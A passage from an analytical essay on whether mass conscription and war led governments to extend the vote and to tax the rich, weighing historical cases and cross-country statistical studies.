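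Equal suffrage came with the revolution of November 1918. Sailors mutinied when the navy prepared for a last battle, garrisons declined to defend the monarchy, and within days a revolutionary government gave the vote to men and women from the age of 20. Ingesson and colleagues expect changes caused by revolt to be sweeping and to come at the end of the fighting, as these did. But it was too late for the old rulers to concede anything. Armed men decided the outcome by changing sides, so of all the episodes in this history, this is the one where replacing them with machines would most obviously have made a difference.

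### Sweden's conscripts and strikers

In 1901, Sweden, which had been at peace since 1814, introduced compulsory military service for all men. Campaigners for the vote immediately took up a new slogan, "One man – one gun – one vote!" In May 1902, more than 120,000 people went on strike for the vote, and conscription was one of their main arguments. According to *The development of democracy in Sweden*, a timeline from the Riksdag (the Swedish parliament), the principle was that people who might have to risk their lives for the country should have full civil rights.

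According to the Riksdag's *The fight for the right to vote*, Swedish conservatives blocked one proposal after another until Arvid Lindman's right-wing government passed a limited reform in 1909, which many hoped would hold back the left's more radical demands. The share of the population with a vote rose from 9 to 19 percent.

Under the new law, a man could vote only if he had completed his military service, paid his taxes, and was free of poor relief and bankruptcy. *Age as a yardstick for political citizenship* (Sandin and Josefsson 2022) shows that conservatives regarded such conditions as guarantees of stability. The same reform raised the voting age for the lower house from 21 to 24, largely out of fear of young, unmarried workers in the towns, who had often just finished their service. Campaigners had used conscription to argue for extending the vote, but legislators made completed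 service one more test of a voter's respectability, and it remained a requirement until 1922.

Revolution elsewhere led to Sweden's next extension of the vote. Sweden stayed out of the First World War but suffered food shortages, and many people felt that their work for the country's defence had earned them the vote. In late 1918, weeks after the German Empire collapsed, the right-wing parties accepted universal suffrage for men and women. The Riksdag's history concludes that refusing would have carried a tangible risk of violent upheaval, and adds that the king and prominent businessmen had already come out in favour of reform. Conservatives again won a concession in return, this time a voting age of 27 for the upper house.

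In Sweden, conscription gave campaigners a good argument for the vote, and the labour movement could back it by stopping work. It is hard to know how much the slogan added. Industrial workers in many countries struck for the vote without being able to cite military service. Belgium's general strike of 1893, for example, won all adult men a vote while Belgians could still pay a substitute to serve for them.

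### Canada in 1917

Robert Borden's wartime government in Canada extended the vote to secure conscription. It introduced compulsory service in August 1917, against fierce opposition in Quebec and among many farmers, and faced an election that December. Before the election, it passed two laws. The Military Voters Act let everyone in the Canadian forces vote, including men under 21, military nurses and Indigenous soldiers who had no vote as civilians. The Wartime Elections Act extended the vote to the wives, widows, mothers, sisters and daughters of men serving overseas.

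The second law also took the vote away from conscientious objectors and from most people from enemy countries who had become British subjects after March 1902, except those with a son, grandson or brother on active service.

The government gave votes to people who already had a stake in sending reinforcements and took them from people it expected to vote against conscription. Although this looks like an exchange of votes for service, it was not an attempt to win over reluctant men, and those who most resented the draft got nothing for it. Borden won the election, and soldiers voted for his side by a huge margin. In 1918 Parliament gave most other women the federal vote as well, so the temporary measure for soldiers' relatives helped lead to a general right.

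Canada, a democracy, withdrew the vote within a few weeks by ordinary legislation, in order to raise an army. The formal models assume that nobody can withdraw the vote after granting it.

### Soldiers who fought and stayed excluded

In *War and Rights*, Rousseau compares two views of how war affects rights. The "garrison state" view holds that a severe threat pushes a country toward autocracy. The other is that in large wars, leaders have to offer reluctant populations political or economic rights to win them over. Rousseau argues that both are partly correct, because war reduces rights in the short term but longer and bigger wars expand them. Rousseau tests this on groups with little power, including African Americans in the two world wars and the Tirailleurs Sénégalais, infantrymen France recruited across its West African colonies.

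About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army during the American Civil War. In his last public speech, Abraham Lincoln said he would like the vote to go to the "very intelligent" among Black men and to those who had served as soldiers. Congress went much further, and by 1870 the Constitution forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Black men's military service had helped to make the case for this change, as had the Republican Party's need for votes in the defeated South, where the party had an army to enforce the new rules.

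Those soldiers soon left, and white Southerners used violence, and later poll taxes and literacy tests, to keep Black people from voting. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. The right to vote remained in the Constitution, but Black veterans could not protect it once the federal government stopped using force on their side.

Service in the world wars did not restore Black Americans' voting rights in the South. Some 370,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, and many came home to race riots and lynchings. More than a million served in the Second. In 1948 the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to lead a campaign of draft refusal unless the government ended segregation in the forces. President Truman, who also needed Black votes in the North that autumn, ordered equal treatment in the forces a few months later.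 This is one of the clearest cases of people using the threat to withhold service, and it won them better conditions within the military. Black Southerners gained effective voting rights only with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, after a decade of mass protest.

Ronald Krebs's *Fighting for Rights* (2006) argues that military service helps minorities win rights by giving them a persuasive argument. A minority can contrast its sacrifices in battle with the way the state treats it, and leaders who have praised those sacrifices struggle to reply. Krebs compares African Americans between the First World War and the Korean War with Arab citizens of Israel, where the state conscripts Druze men but not most other Arabs. Druze campaigners could appeal to their service and had more success than other Arab citizens. The argument depends on leaders already describing citizenship as something people earn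 by serving, and it helps a group less if the public is not ready to hear its claims. Asquith recognised the difficulty for leaders in 1916, when he warned that giving soldiers the vote would leave him with no answer to women who wanted it too.

Colonial Senegal is an unusually clear example of people securing citizenship in exchange for military service. Residents of four coastal towns had long been able to vote, but their status as citizens was uncertain. In 1914 they elected Blaise Diagne to the French parliament, where he offered their military service in exchange for a clear statement that they were citizens. Laws passed in 1915 and 1916 put this exchange into effect.

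France recruited nearly 200,000 West Africans as Tirailleurs during the First World War, often by force, and about 30,000 of them died. Most came from the interior, which had no deputy in the French parliament, and few of the survivors became citizens. In December 1944, at Thiaroye near Dakar, French troops shot dead at least 35 Tirailleurs who had returned from German prison camps and were demanding their back pay. France granted citizenship to the inhabitants of its colonies in 1946, but gave them an equal vote only in 1956.

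The two groups served the same state in the same war, and France needed the men from the interior more because there were many more of them. But the townsmen already had the vote and a member of parliament who could bargain with the government. France could coerce the men from the interior, so it didn't need to bargain with them.

### Women's suffrage

Women are the hardest group to fit into a theory that links the vote to military service, and in Britain they were also the largest group of new voters. The usual explanation for why they won the vote is their war work. Gullace describes how suffrage societies pointed to women in munitions factories and in hospital units near the front, and argued that patriotism should count for more than sex. Many former opponents accepted this argument. *Extension of the franchise* (2017), the Church Times' reprint of its comment at the time, reports that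 only 55 MPs voted against women's suffrage in June 1917, and that the majority in favour was 330.

However, the law left out most of the young, single women who had filled the factories. It required women to be at least 30 and to qualify as local electors or be married to one. Gullace explains the age limit as a compromise that rewarded the mothers of soldiers and kept women from outnumbering men at the polls. In 1928, during peacetime, Parliament gave women the vote on equal terms with men. This added about five million voters, according to the University of Reading's *The Representation of the People Act 1928*.

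Peplow mentions another reason, the suspension of militant campaigning during the war. Before 1914, suffragettes had smashed windows and burned buildings, and politicians who gave way would have seemed to yield to violence. Once the militants stopped, their opponents could change their minds and credit the munitions workers. If that is right, the war helped women partly by reducing the pressure on the government, the opposite of what the revolt-threat theory predicts.

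Comparisons with other countries further weaken the case that war won women the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without conscription, after a petition with about 32,000 signatures. Australia followed for most women in 1902, and Finland in 1906. French women also made shells during the First World War, and France lost about 1.4 million men, but the Senate blocked women's suffrage and they first voted in 1945. Levy's "republican exchange", which includes women's votes after wars, does not easily explain the French case.

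A state that grants rights because people fight has a reason to refuse them to those who do not, and in Switzerland this worked against women. The constitution of 1848 made Swiss men both voters and soldiers. Women's suffrage needed a majority of male voters in a referendum, and about two-thirds of them rejected it in 1959 before a similar majority accepted it in 1971. Opponents had long argued that women should not vote because they did not do military service. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men by custom carried a sword or bayonet to the open-air assembly as proof of their right to vote, and women could not vote on cantonal matters until the federal court intervened in 1990.

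### Need, timing and organization

Sorting the episodes by how badly the government needed soldiers gives an untidy result.

| Episode | Need for soldiers | Who was pressing for the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1893 | None | A large petition movement | Women gain the vote |
| Sweden, 1902–09 | Moderate, in peacetime | Strikers, liberals and socialists | Most men over 24 gain it |
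| North Germany, 1866–67 | High but brief | Liberals and nationalists | Men over 25 gain it, except serving soldiers |
| Britain, August 1916 | Acute | A few MPs and the suffrage societies | Asquith refuses |
| Britain, 1917–18 | Acute | All parties, after a compromise | Nearly all men and most women over 30 gain it |
| Prussia, 1917–18 | Acute | Socialists and strikers | A promise, a rejection, then revolution |
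| Senegal's four towns, 1915–16 | Acute | Their own deputy in Paris | Secure citizenship |
| Interior of French West Africa, 1914–18 | Acute | Nobody with a seat in parliament | Almost nothing |

Results varied widely among states that acutely needed soldiers, and people also gained the vote where there was no such need. Organization explains the results better. Groups that won the vote usually had a party, a union, a petition or a deputy, and the need for soldiers seems to have increased what such organizations could demand. The Prussian socialists are an exception, since they were very well organized but still lost until the army fell apart. Britain's unenfranchised men are the opposite exception, since they gained the vote without ever having a movement of their own.

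Timing also mattered. British and Canadian soldiers got the vote while their governments still needed them, but the Prussians had to wait until after the war, and their government broke its promise. Three cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with what economists say about the commitment problem.

These countries are also not a fair sample. Writers on war and democracy often cite Britain in 1918 because it had a big army and passed a big reform at the same time. They could equally have chosen Japan, which introduced conscription in 1873 but did not give all adult men the vote until 1925, in peacetime. Linking reforms to wars by date is just as risky, because Europe fought so often in the nineteenth century that most reforms happened close to a war. This is how the German suffrage of 1867 came to be linked to the wrong war.

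In Australia, voting rights for most white men came long before any mass army. Most of the colonies gave them the vote in the 1850s. When the government wanted to conscript men for the First World War, it asked voters to approve conscription in 1916 and again in 1917, and they refused both times.

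## Cross-country statistics on conscription and the vote

Finding out whether Britain in 1918 or Australia in the 1850s was more typical requires looking at many countries, and counting both the years in which governments extended the vote and the years in which they could have but did not. Ingesson and colleagues have done this for countries around the world since 1817, and their study is the strongest statistical support for the quid pro quo mechanism.

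### Conscript armies at war

Ingesson and colleagues treated each country in each year as one observation. They started with 9,480 of these country-years and dropped those in which all adult men already had the vote, which left 1,371. In 47 of these, about 3 percent, the government extended the vote to men of a lower social class, sometimes together with women. The earliest extension was Portugal's in 1834 and the latest was Brazil's in 1985.

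A country counts as having conscription if it relied mainly on compulsion to fill its army. Nathan Toronto, who collected these data, looked for "a non-trivial number" of forced recruits. Ingesson and colleagues rechecked thirteen countries and mostly agreed with Toronto, though they sometimes found it hard to decide what "non-trivial" meant. A country counts as being at war if it took part in sustained combat that killed at least 1,000 people in battle within twelve months. Neither definition depends on how many men served, so a short colonial campaign with a few thousand draftees can count the same as the Somme. The study therefore tests the effect of conscription rather than of mass armies.

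Overall, countries with conscription were no more likely than others to extend the vote. A difference appeared only in wartime. The table gives the predicted chance that a country would extend the vote to more men in a given year, after allowing for its income, economic growth, urbanization, family farms and dependence on oil and minerals.

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
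| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If the effects of conscription and war added up, a country with both would have a chance of about 2.3 percent, since war makes no difference in the top row. To allow for a larger combined effect, statisticians add an interaction term, which is one variable multiplied by the other. Here it equals 1 when a country has both conscription and a war, and 0 otherwise. The term captures whatever the combination does beyond the two separate effects, and in this case that accounts for nearly all of the combined effect.

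A yearly chance of 11.9 percent of extending the vote comes to about 40 percent over a four-year war, compared with 9 percent over four years of peace. So even by these figures, most countries that fought a four-year war with conscripts would not have done so during it.

### Exchange or fear

Ingesson and colleagues infer that governments were compensating men for service, not trying to prevent a revolt. They expected fear of revolt to lead to wider reforms, so they tested whether conscription made a transition to democracy more likely. Across 6,317 country-years of authoritarian rule, they found no sign that it did, either in general or just after a war.

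This inference depends on what frightened rulers would do. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, a study of revolution and the vote in Europe, Aidt and Jensen (2014) argue that such rulers would concede as little as they could. The vote is a visible concession, and an elite that grants it can still keep an upper house or an open ballot. Aidt and Jensen therefore think broad measures of democracy are unsuitable for testing the effect of the revolt threat. If they are right, that threat would also extend the vote and change little else.

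The test for the aftermath of war is also weak. Only about 2 percent of the observations with full data follow the end of a war, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on wartime voting rights.

Ingesson and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where the theory predicts none. No country in their data conscripted women on a large scale, so conscription should not have helped women get the vote. If conscription had appeared to help women, some other feature of wartime would probably explain the men's gains too. The researchers found no such effect in war or in peace.

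The placebo test covers only laws that gave the vote to women alone. A law that enfranchised poorer men and women together, as Britain's did in 1918, counts as a male extension. The test therefore leaves out the laws through which war most plausibly helped women. According to Teele's *Women & the Vote* (2020), women gained the vote as part of a universal reform in 15 percent of the countries that granted it. In 44 percent they gained it gradually, after some men already had it, and Teele argues that this happened when politicians facing competition expected women to support their party. Conscription would have no effect on reforms with that motive, whether governments had enfranchised men out of fairness or out of fear. The estimate for women is also too imprecise to rule out a wartime effect as large as the one for men.

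Ingesson and colleagues themselves attribute British women's gains in 1918 mainly to their support for the war effort. They quote David Lloyd George, then prime minister, who later wrote that conscription had made the country see the injustice of sending millions of men to risk their lives for a policy they had no part in making. He thought the women who waited for them suffered the same injustice. But if the exchange covers women's contribution to the war, it predicts gains for women in wartime, so the placebo test is no longer a valid test of it.

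### About 25 extensions

The 11.9 percent comes from a smaller sample than the 1,371 country-years, because many countries lack data on income or farms. The model with all the controls estimates twelve effects from 837 country-years, which contain only about 25 extensions. The interaction is statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a very slight effect to one that multiplies the odds almost fiftyfold.

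The comparison with countries that had no conscription is especially unreliable. Conscription was in force in 87 percent of these country-years, leaving about 110 without it. If wars were equally common in both groups, only about 15 of those 110 were years of war. Britain, which relied on volunteers until 1916, may account for many of the 110.

Leaving out the controls keeps nearly all the country-years and gives different estimates. In peacetime, countries with conscription then have about half the odds of extending the vote that countries without it have. A country with conscription that is at war has about twice the odds of a peaceful country without conscription, compared with about nine times the odds when the controls are included. The interaction between conscription and war is significant either way, but the estimated gain from conscription depends heavily on the choice of model.

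In the study's favour, the interaction also holds up under several other changes to the analysis. Ingesson and colleagues compared each country only with itself at other times, which removes fixed differences between countries such as Britain and Brazil. They also measured whether a country had introduced conscription in the previous five years, instead of whether it had conscription at all. The result stayed significant and about the same size.

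Timing is harder to settle. The main model relates each extension to whether the country was at war the year before, so it counts a law passed in 1919, when the threat of revolt should have been greatest, as a wartime law. To address this, Ingesson and colleagues repeated the analysis with war measured in the same year and again found a similar result. But yearly data cannot separate February 1918, when Britain passed its Act, from December 1918, when soldiers across Europe were going home.

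They also argue that no single period drives their findings, because the extensions run from 1834 to 1985. But the first and last dates are weak evidence of how the cases in between are spread. Aidt and Jensen date about 35 franchise reforms in twelve Western European countries between 1820 and 1938, and eight of them cluster around the First World War, between 1915 and 1919. Four of the eight were in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which all stayed neutral. The other four were in Britain, Belgium, Germany and Italy, and by these dates only Britain's is a clear case of a government extending the vote while its country was still fighting.

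The sample also leaves out countries that gave all men the vote before the data begin. Ingesson and colleagues mention the United States, where this had happened at least on paper. In the remaining countries, men got the vote later, and the causes may have been different.

### Army size and unrest

Adam Przeworski and collaborators compiled the record of suffrage extensions that Ingesson and colleagues use. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) drew a different conclusion from it, that the poorer classes fought their way into politics. He analysed 348 extensions and found them more frequent after political unrest. The size of a country's armed forces "never matters" in the results. Ticchi and Vindigni's model might lead one to expect rulers to extend the vote before they mobilize, so Przeworski also tested the growth of the armed forces over the following year, which made no difference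 either. Nor did the frequency of extensions differ between war years and years that were neither shortly before nor shortly after a war.

Przeworski looked at war and army size but not at the combination of war and conscription, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile. Most countries in Ingesson and colleagues' sample had conscription, so a large effect in conscript countries at war should also show up in wartime as a whole. Their figures imply that the yearly chance of extending the vote was about 10 percent in wartime and 2 percent in peacetime. Differences in the countries, years or controls used could explain why Przeworski found no such gap.

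Przeworski did find that countries were much more likely to lower the voting age after wars. Of the 158 reductions, 98 came when suffrage was already universal. Since young men do most of the fighting, this may be the clearest sign in the data that military service helped people gain the vote. Ingesson and colleagues miss it because they count only extensions to lower social classes. Lowering the voting age is a smaller concession than enfranchising a new class, though, since a man of 19 would have had the vote in a few years anyway.

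Military service could also disqualify men from voting. Electoral rules excluded military personnel in 1,003 country-years in Przeworski's data. France did the opposite in 1795, when a new constitution gave the vote to men who paid a direct tax or had fought in at least one campaign. This was a very direct exchange of service for votes, but Ingesson and colleagues' sample doesn't include it because it begins two decades later.

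### Revolutions next door

Aidt and Jensen tried to measure the threat of revolt itself. There is little direct data on fear of revolt, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy. Rulers and radicals in Copenhagen can see from an uprising in Paris that revolution is possible, and Danish voting law is very unlikely to have caused that uprising. They listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938, and based their main estimates on the 16 most important.

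In the twelve Western European countries, one more major revolution abroad raised the share of men with the vote by almost two percentage points in the short run and about 30 in the long run. It also slightly more than doubled the odds of a reform in the same year. Aidt and Jensen describe the increase as 75 percent, and repeat the figure in Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, but their coefficient of 0.75 is on a logarithmic scale. Revolutions had more effect on nearby countries, and less on very unequal ones, where the rich had more to fear from poor voters.

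In this study, it is also hard to separate the effect of a revolution from everything else that happened that year, because European revolutions came in waves. The year and the country together explain 98 percent of the variation in the simplest measure of the threat. When Aidt and Jensen remove whatever was common to each year and rely on distance from the revolution, the estimate shrinks a little and becomes less certain. But they get almost the same estimate when they stop in 1913, so their result does not depend on 1917–19, when the effects of war and revolution are nearly impossible to tell apart.

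Aidt and Jensen also found that the share of voters was three to four percentage points higher in countries at war, other things being equal, but that these countries were no more likely to pass a reform in a given year. They lacked good enough data on armies to examine conscription, so this is not a direct test of the exchange. Still, in two of the three studies, war has no visible effect on when governments extended the vote.

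Examining the cases one by one gives less support to both mechanisms. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman judges that the wish to motivate citizens to fight fits about 5 percent of democratizations since 1800, and at most 8 percent, depending on the definition. One example is Italy's reform of 1912, when conscripts were dying in Libya. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about revolution also fits only about 5 percent. Unrest came before at least three-quarters of democratizations, but often the rulers were overthrown and their successors introduced the reforms. Treisman's cases are transitions to freer government, and many date from long after most men had the vote, so the figures for suffrage extensions alone could be higher.

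### Conscripts and coups

These data don't support George Marshall's argument for citizen-soldiers. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription made democracies less likely to break down or suffer a coup. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Conscripts also helped carry out Chile's 1973 coup. Ingesson and colleagues suggest that conscripts find it hard to coordinate a refusal, and that conscript armies rely on professional officers, whose attitudes matter more than how the army recruits its soldiers.

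A null result like this could hide a real benefit. Ingesson and colleagues cite a theory by the economist Antonis Adam that unstable democracies adopt conscription to reduce the risk of coups. If so, the countries with conscripts were already in more danger, and conscription could have protected them without making them safer than the rest. A coup also tests soldiers differently from an order to fire on a crowd, since plotters may need only a few loyal units and can hide their plans from the others.

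Stephan Pfaffenzeller's *Conscription and Democracy* (2010) had already found that conscription affected neither democracy nor its stability. According to Ingesson and colleagues, Pfaffenzeller used the same conscription data but mostly compared different countries, which can miss changes within a country during a war. Their own study follows countries over time. Its results match Pfaffenzeller's for conscription in general and differ only on men's voting rights in wartime.

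### The share of extensions that war could explain

The figures below are a rough estimate of how much the wartime effect would matter if it were entirely real. Countries were at war in 14 percent of the country-years in the sample behind the 11.9 percent figure, and I again assume that wars were equally common with and without conscription.

| | Country-years | Yearly chance of an extension | Expected extensions |
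|---|---|---|---|
| No conscription | 109 | 1.5% | 2 |
| Conscription, peace | 626 | 2.3% | 14 |
| Conscription, war | 102 | 11.9% | 12 |

Conscript countries at war made 12 of the 28 extensions. At the peacetime rate they would have made about two anyway, so the combination of war and conscription accounts for about 10 of the 28, or a little over a third. Even if all 12 were rewards for service, the share would be only 43 percent.

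The true share is probably lower than a third. Some of those ten extensions may have been concessions to men coming home with rifles, and others may have come a few years earlier than they otherwise would have. That change in timing would help explain why countries with conscription did not extend the vote more often overall. Treisman's 5 percent is a reasonable lower figure, although it concerns a different set of events.

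So most extensions of the vote to poorer men since 1817 need an explanation other than conscription, and fear of unrest has the best statistical support. In many of those cases rulers feared strikers and city crowds rather than conscripts. If machines had replaced only soldiers, rulers would probably still have made most of these concessions.

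## Statistical and experimental evidence on war and taxing the rich

Mass armies have a much clearer link with heavy taxes on the rich than with the vote. The top income tax rate in the United States rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. In France it rose from 2 percent in 1915 to 50 percent in 1920. These are marginal rates, which apply only to income above a threshold, so even millionaires paid a smaller share of their total income.

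The spread of the vote was once the usual explanation for such increases, since poor voters outnumber rich ones. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argued that this explanation leaves out mass warfare. For their later work, they and their assistants used the tax laws of twenty countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America, to record the top tax rates on income and inheritance over two centuries.

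### Countries that mobilized and countries that did not

Taxes on the rich were low in the nineteenth century, even in countries where all men could vote. *Taxation as Compensation*, the law professor Daniel Hemel's review of Scheve and Stasavage's 2016 book, reports that in countries that mobilized for the First World War, the average top income tax rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920. In countries that did not mobilize, it rose from 10 to 17 percent. The 63 percent figure may be too high, because Scheve and Stasavage had earlier plotted the averages for the two groups on a scale that stops at 50, but the gap is large either way.

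The earlier chart comes from *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage 2015), a set of slides with the main statistical results. A country counts as mobilized if it fought another state and had at least 2 percent of its population in the military, the threshold given in the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of the project, *The Conscription of Wealth*. Mobilization raises the top income tax rate by 17 percentage points in a model that compares each country with itself at other times, and by 15 points in a model that accounts for each country's previous rate.

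Neither model shows that universal male suffrage raised the rate. The first estimates an effect of 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so a real increase could easily have gone undetected. The second is much more precise and estimates that suffrage lowered the rate by 2 points. Hemel adds that in 1900 the countries with universal male suffrage had lower top rates, on average, than those without it. But Scheve and Stasavage did not test women's suffrage, which other researchers have linked to progressive economic policies. Even if they had tested it, its effect would be hard to separate from the war's, because women in many countries gained the vote around 1918.

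Inheritance taxes need much less administration than income taxes, so they are a good check on whether early democracies wanted to tax the rich but had too few officials to assess incomes. *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage's 2012 study of inheritance taxes since 1816, again found very strong evidence that mass mobilization raised taxes and little evidence that suffrage did. High inequality does not explain the increases either. In the slides, it does not predict higher top rates, although high top rates do predict lower inequality later.

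Juliana Londoño Vélez found a similar effect of war in a large sample of mostly rich countries, according to the abstract in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). That test used some of Scheve and Stasavage's data, so it is not fully independent of their work.

All these studies depend on two wars, which is their main weakness. Scheve and Stasavage's first model has 615 observations, but nearly all its evidence on mass war comes from comparing combatants with bystanders in 1914–18 and 1939–45. The combatants were allies and enemies who watched each other's tax policies, so they are not independent cases. The bystanders also raised their top tax rates sharply during the Second World War.

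In Britain, taxes rose by a greater proportion for the rich than for everyone else, which high top rates alone would not show. The table, from figures that Scheve and Stasavage reproduce, gives the share of income paid in all taxes, including taxes on goods.

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| £500 | 4.4% | 10.2% | 18.4% |
| £2,000 | 4.9% | 24.0% | 40.5% |
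| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 90.7% |

During the First World War the burden on the poorest group nearly doubled, and the burden on the richest rose sixfold.

When prices and wages rise but tax thresholds stay the same, ordinary earners start to owe income tax. Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté (2019), in *Income tax progressivity and war inflation during the two World Wars*, estimate what the income taxes of Sweden, Britain and the United States would have looked like without inflation, and find that it partly undid the effect of higher top rates on progressivity. In the United States, the income tax threshold fell from about eight times the country's output per head in 1914 to 1.2 times in 1920. They also find that inflation made the income tax raise far more money, so the tax redistributed more overall.

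### Compensation for unequal sacrifice

In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the opening chapter of their book, Scheve and Stasavage (2016) attribute these increases to what they call compensatory arguments, which hold that the state has already given the rich some advantage and that a higher tax makes up for it. In the world wars, states conscripted labour but not capital, and the owners of capital also profited from wartime demand. The British Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men.

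Two other ideas of fairness compete with this one. Some people think the rich should pay a higher rate because they can afford it. Others think everyone should pay the same rate, just as everyone has one vote. Someone in the second group will normally oppose progressive taxation, but may accept it in wartime as a way to restore equal treatment. Scheve and Stasavage think compensatory arguments are so powerful because they can win over people who aren't persuaded that the rich should pay more just because they can afford it.

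Unlike the quid pro quo mechanism, this one depends on other citizens agreeing that the state has treated soldiers unfairly, and on politicians wanting those citizens' votes. It therefore works mainly in countries that already hold meaningful elections.

Scheve and Stasavage classified the main argument of each speech in the British Parliament's income tax debates of 1909 and 1914 to 1918. According to Hemel, compensatory arguments made up less than 6 percent of the fairness arguments before the war and 62 percent during it. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917, but the government announced conscription in May and introduced income tax legislation in July. In that autumn's election, the Liberals complained that the government's policy "conscripts human life only", and the government's side promised to conscript wealth through taxation.

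A reviewer of *Taxing the Rich* in EuropeNow finds its evidence on how war changed tax policy less systematic than its comparison of countries, but broadly convincing. Hemel is more doubtful, partly because the "compensatory" category is so wide. It includes arguments that the poor are dying, that the rich are profiting from the war, and the old complaint that taxes on food and drink fall mainly on the poor. A count that combines these arguments cannot show how much conscription mattered.

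One of Scheve and Stasavage's own examples raises the same doubt. In 1914 David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, told Parliament that with millions volunteering to risk their lives, men who could not volunteer "are not going to grudge a fair share of their possessions". Britain did not introduce conscription until more than a year later, so a politician could use soldiers' sacrifice to argue for taxes even when service was voluntary.

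### Fairness or bargaining power

Hemel proposes that soldiers and workers may simply have bargained hard. The armies of 1914–45 needed more young men than the rich could supply, and people who have something scarce can demand a lot in return for it. Talk of fairness may have been a polite way of describing what they demanded.

The bargaining and fairness explanations are hard to tell apart because both connect taxes to mass mobilization, but timing helps somewhat. Soldiers should have the most bargaining power during a war, but Britain's top tax rate peaked at 60 percent in 1920 and 1921, after most of the soldiers had gone home. Fairness can explain this more easily, because the country still had to decide who would pay off the war debt.

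American politics in the Second World War suggests the opposite. In October 1943, Franklin Roosevelt's Treasury asked Congress for tax increases worth $10.4 billion. Congress passed $1.2 billion, mostly in taxes on consumption, and overrode Roosevelt's veto. In *Was Nazi Germany an “Accommodating Dictatorship”?*, the historian Marc Buggeln thinks the main reason was probably that the wealthy had become less willing to make sacrifices once victory was in sight. American soldiers were still dying in large numbers, so the fairness case for taxing the rich had not weakened.

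Neither explanation accounts well for how long high taxes lasted. Hemel notes that the American top rate stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 percent just as the country was sending more troops to Vietnam. Many of the men who paid the high rates in the 1960s had fought in the 1940s. In Scheve and Stasavage's second model, about half the effect of a war should have disappeared after 15 years. They answer that high rates became the status quo, which the left then had to defend without a compensatory argument, so rates were bound to fall eventually. This is plausible but difficult to refute, because it predicts that rates will fall without predicting when.

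Elections offer another test because a government that needs soldiers has to bargain with them whether or not they can vote. This table shows how much mobilization raised the top income tax rate in each of the slides' two models.

| | Comparing each country with itself | Allowing for the previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| No competitive elections | 1 point | 11 points |
| Competitive elections | 24 points | 16 points |

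The difference between the rows is statistically significant only in the first model. So competitive elections probably made the effect of war larger, but how much larger is unclear, and few countries in the data fought a mass war without such elections.

Nazi Germany is the best-studied of those few. It needed soldiers desperately, and its leaders feared losing popular support. Götz Aly's well-known book *Hitler's Beneficiaries* claims that the regime therefore spared the masses and taxed the wealthy heavily. Buggeln compares the regime's taxes with those of its enemies and finds that it did less to tax the rich than they did.

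| Top rate in 1944 | Germany | Japan | Sweden | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 65% | 74% | 69% | 97.5% | 94% |
| Inheritance by an only child | 15% | 60% | 20% | 65% | 77% |

When the war began, Germany added a surcharge to its income tax but capped the total at 65 percent. After that, its leaders could not agree on whom to tax. Hitler and Joseph Goebbels worried that higher taxes would turn workers against the war, and Hermann Göring wanted relief for people with high incomes. The state borrowed instead, and by 1944 loans covered about three-quarters of its war costs, compared with about half in Britain and the United States. In 1943 Hitler signed a special law to protect the Krupp family, who made arms, from an inheritance tax bill that the finance ministry had estimated at 120 million marks or more.

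German workers had some leverage. The regime abolished extra pay for overtime and Sunday work in September 1939 and restored it within three months, after a public outcry. Fear of unrest limited what the regime took from workers, but it did not lead the regime to take much more from the rich. This fits the idea that demands for compensation need parties and elections to be effective.

One dictatorship is not enough evidence to decide the question, though. Germany could also plunder the countries it occupied, and it planned to make its defeated enemies pay for the war. Its top income tax rate was already higher than most in 1938, which left less room to raise it. Japan was not a democracy either, but it taxed large inheritances almost as heavily as Britain did.

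### Debt, destruction and the strength of the rich

A simpler explanation is that governments at war tax the rich because they need money and the rich have it. British public debt rose from 30 percent of national output in 1913 to 144 percent in 1918. Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté cite historians who think revenue was the main motive. John Witte found little sign that American politicians in the First World War wanted to redistribute income for its own sake. Enrique Rodriguez thought neutral Sweden turned to progressive taxes mainly because they were the best way to raise money.

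Scheve and Stasavage reply that the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. They also ask why governments taxed the very rich so much more heavily than the merely well-off, who had plenty of money too. Both points count against the idea that governments had no choice. Debt may still have mattered, because a government with other ways to raise the money might have found the rich the easiest people to tax.

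In *War mobilization or war destruction?* (2019), the political scientist Lukas Haffert uses top income and inheritance tax rates in twenty developed economies to study the effect of wartime destruction. Haffert finds some evidence that countries with badly damaged houses, factories and railways raised taxes on the rich much less than other combatants. In West Germany after 1945, politicians argued that the country needed private capital to rebuild. Most of its industrial plant had survived well, but people did not know that at the time. British politicians also worried about investment, but Haffert argues that such worries carried less weight in less damaged countries.

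If taxes on the rich depended only on need, Haffert should have found the opposite, since ruined countries presumably needed money most. His finding also limits the compensatory argument. Soldiers' families in a ruined country have at least as good a claim to compensation as those in an intact one, but they also need jobs, and they may accept low taxes on the rich if they think this will bring back the factories.

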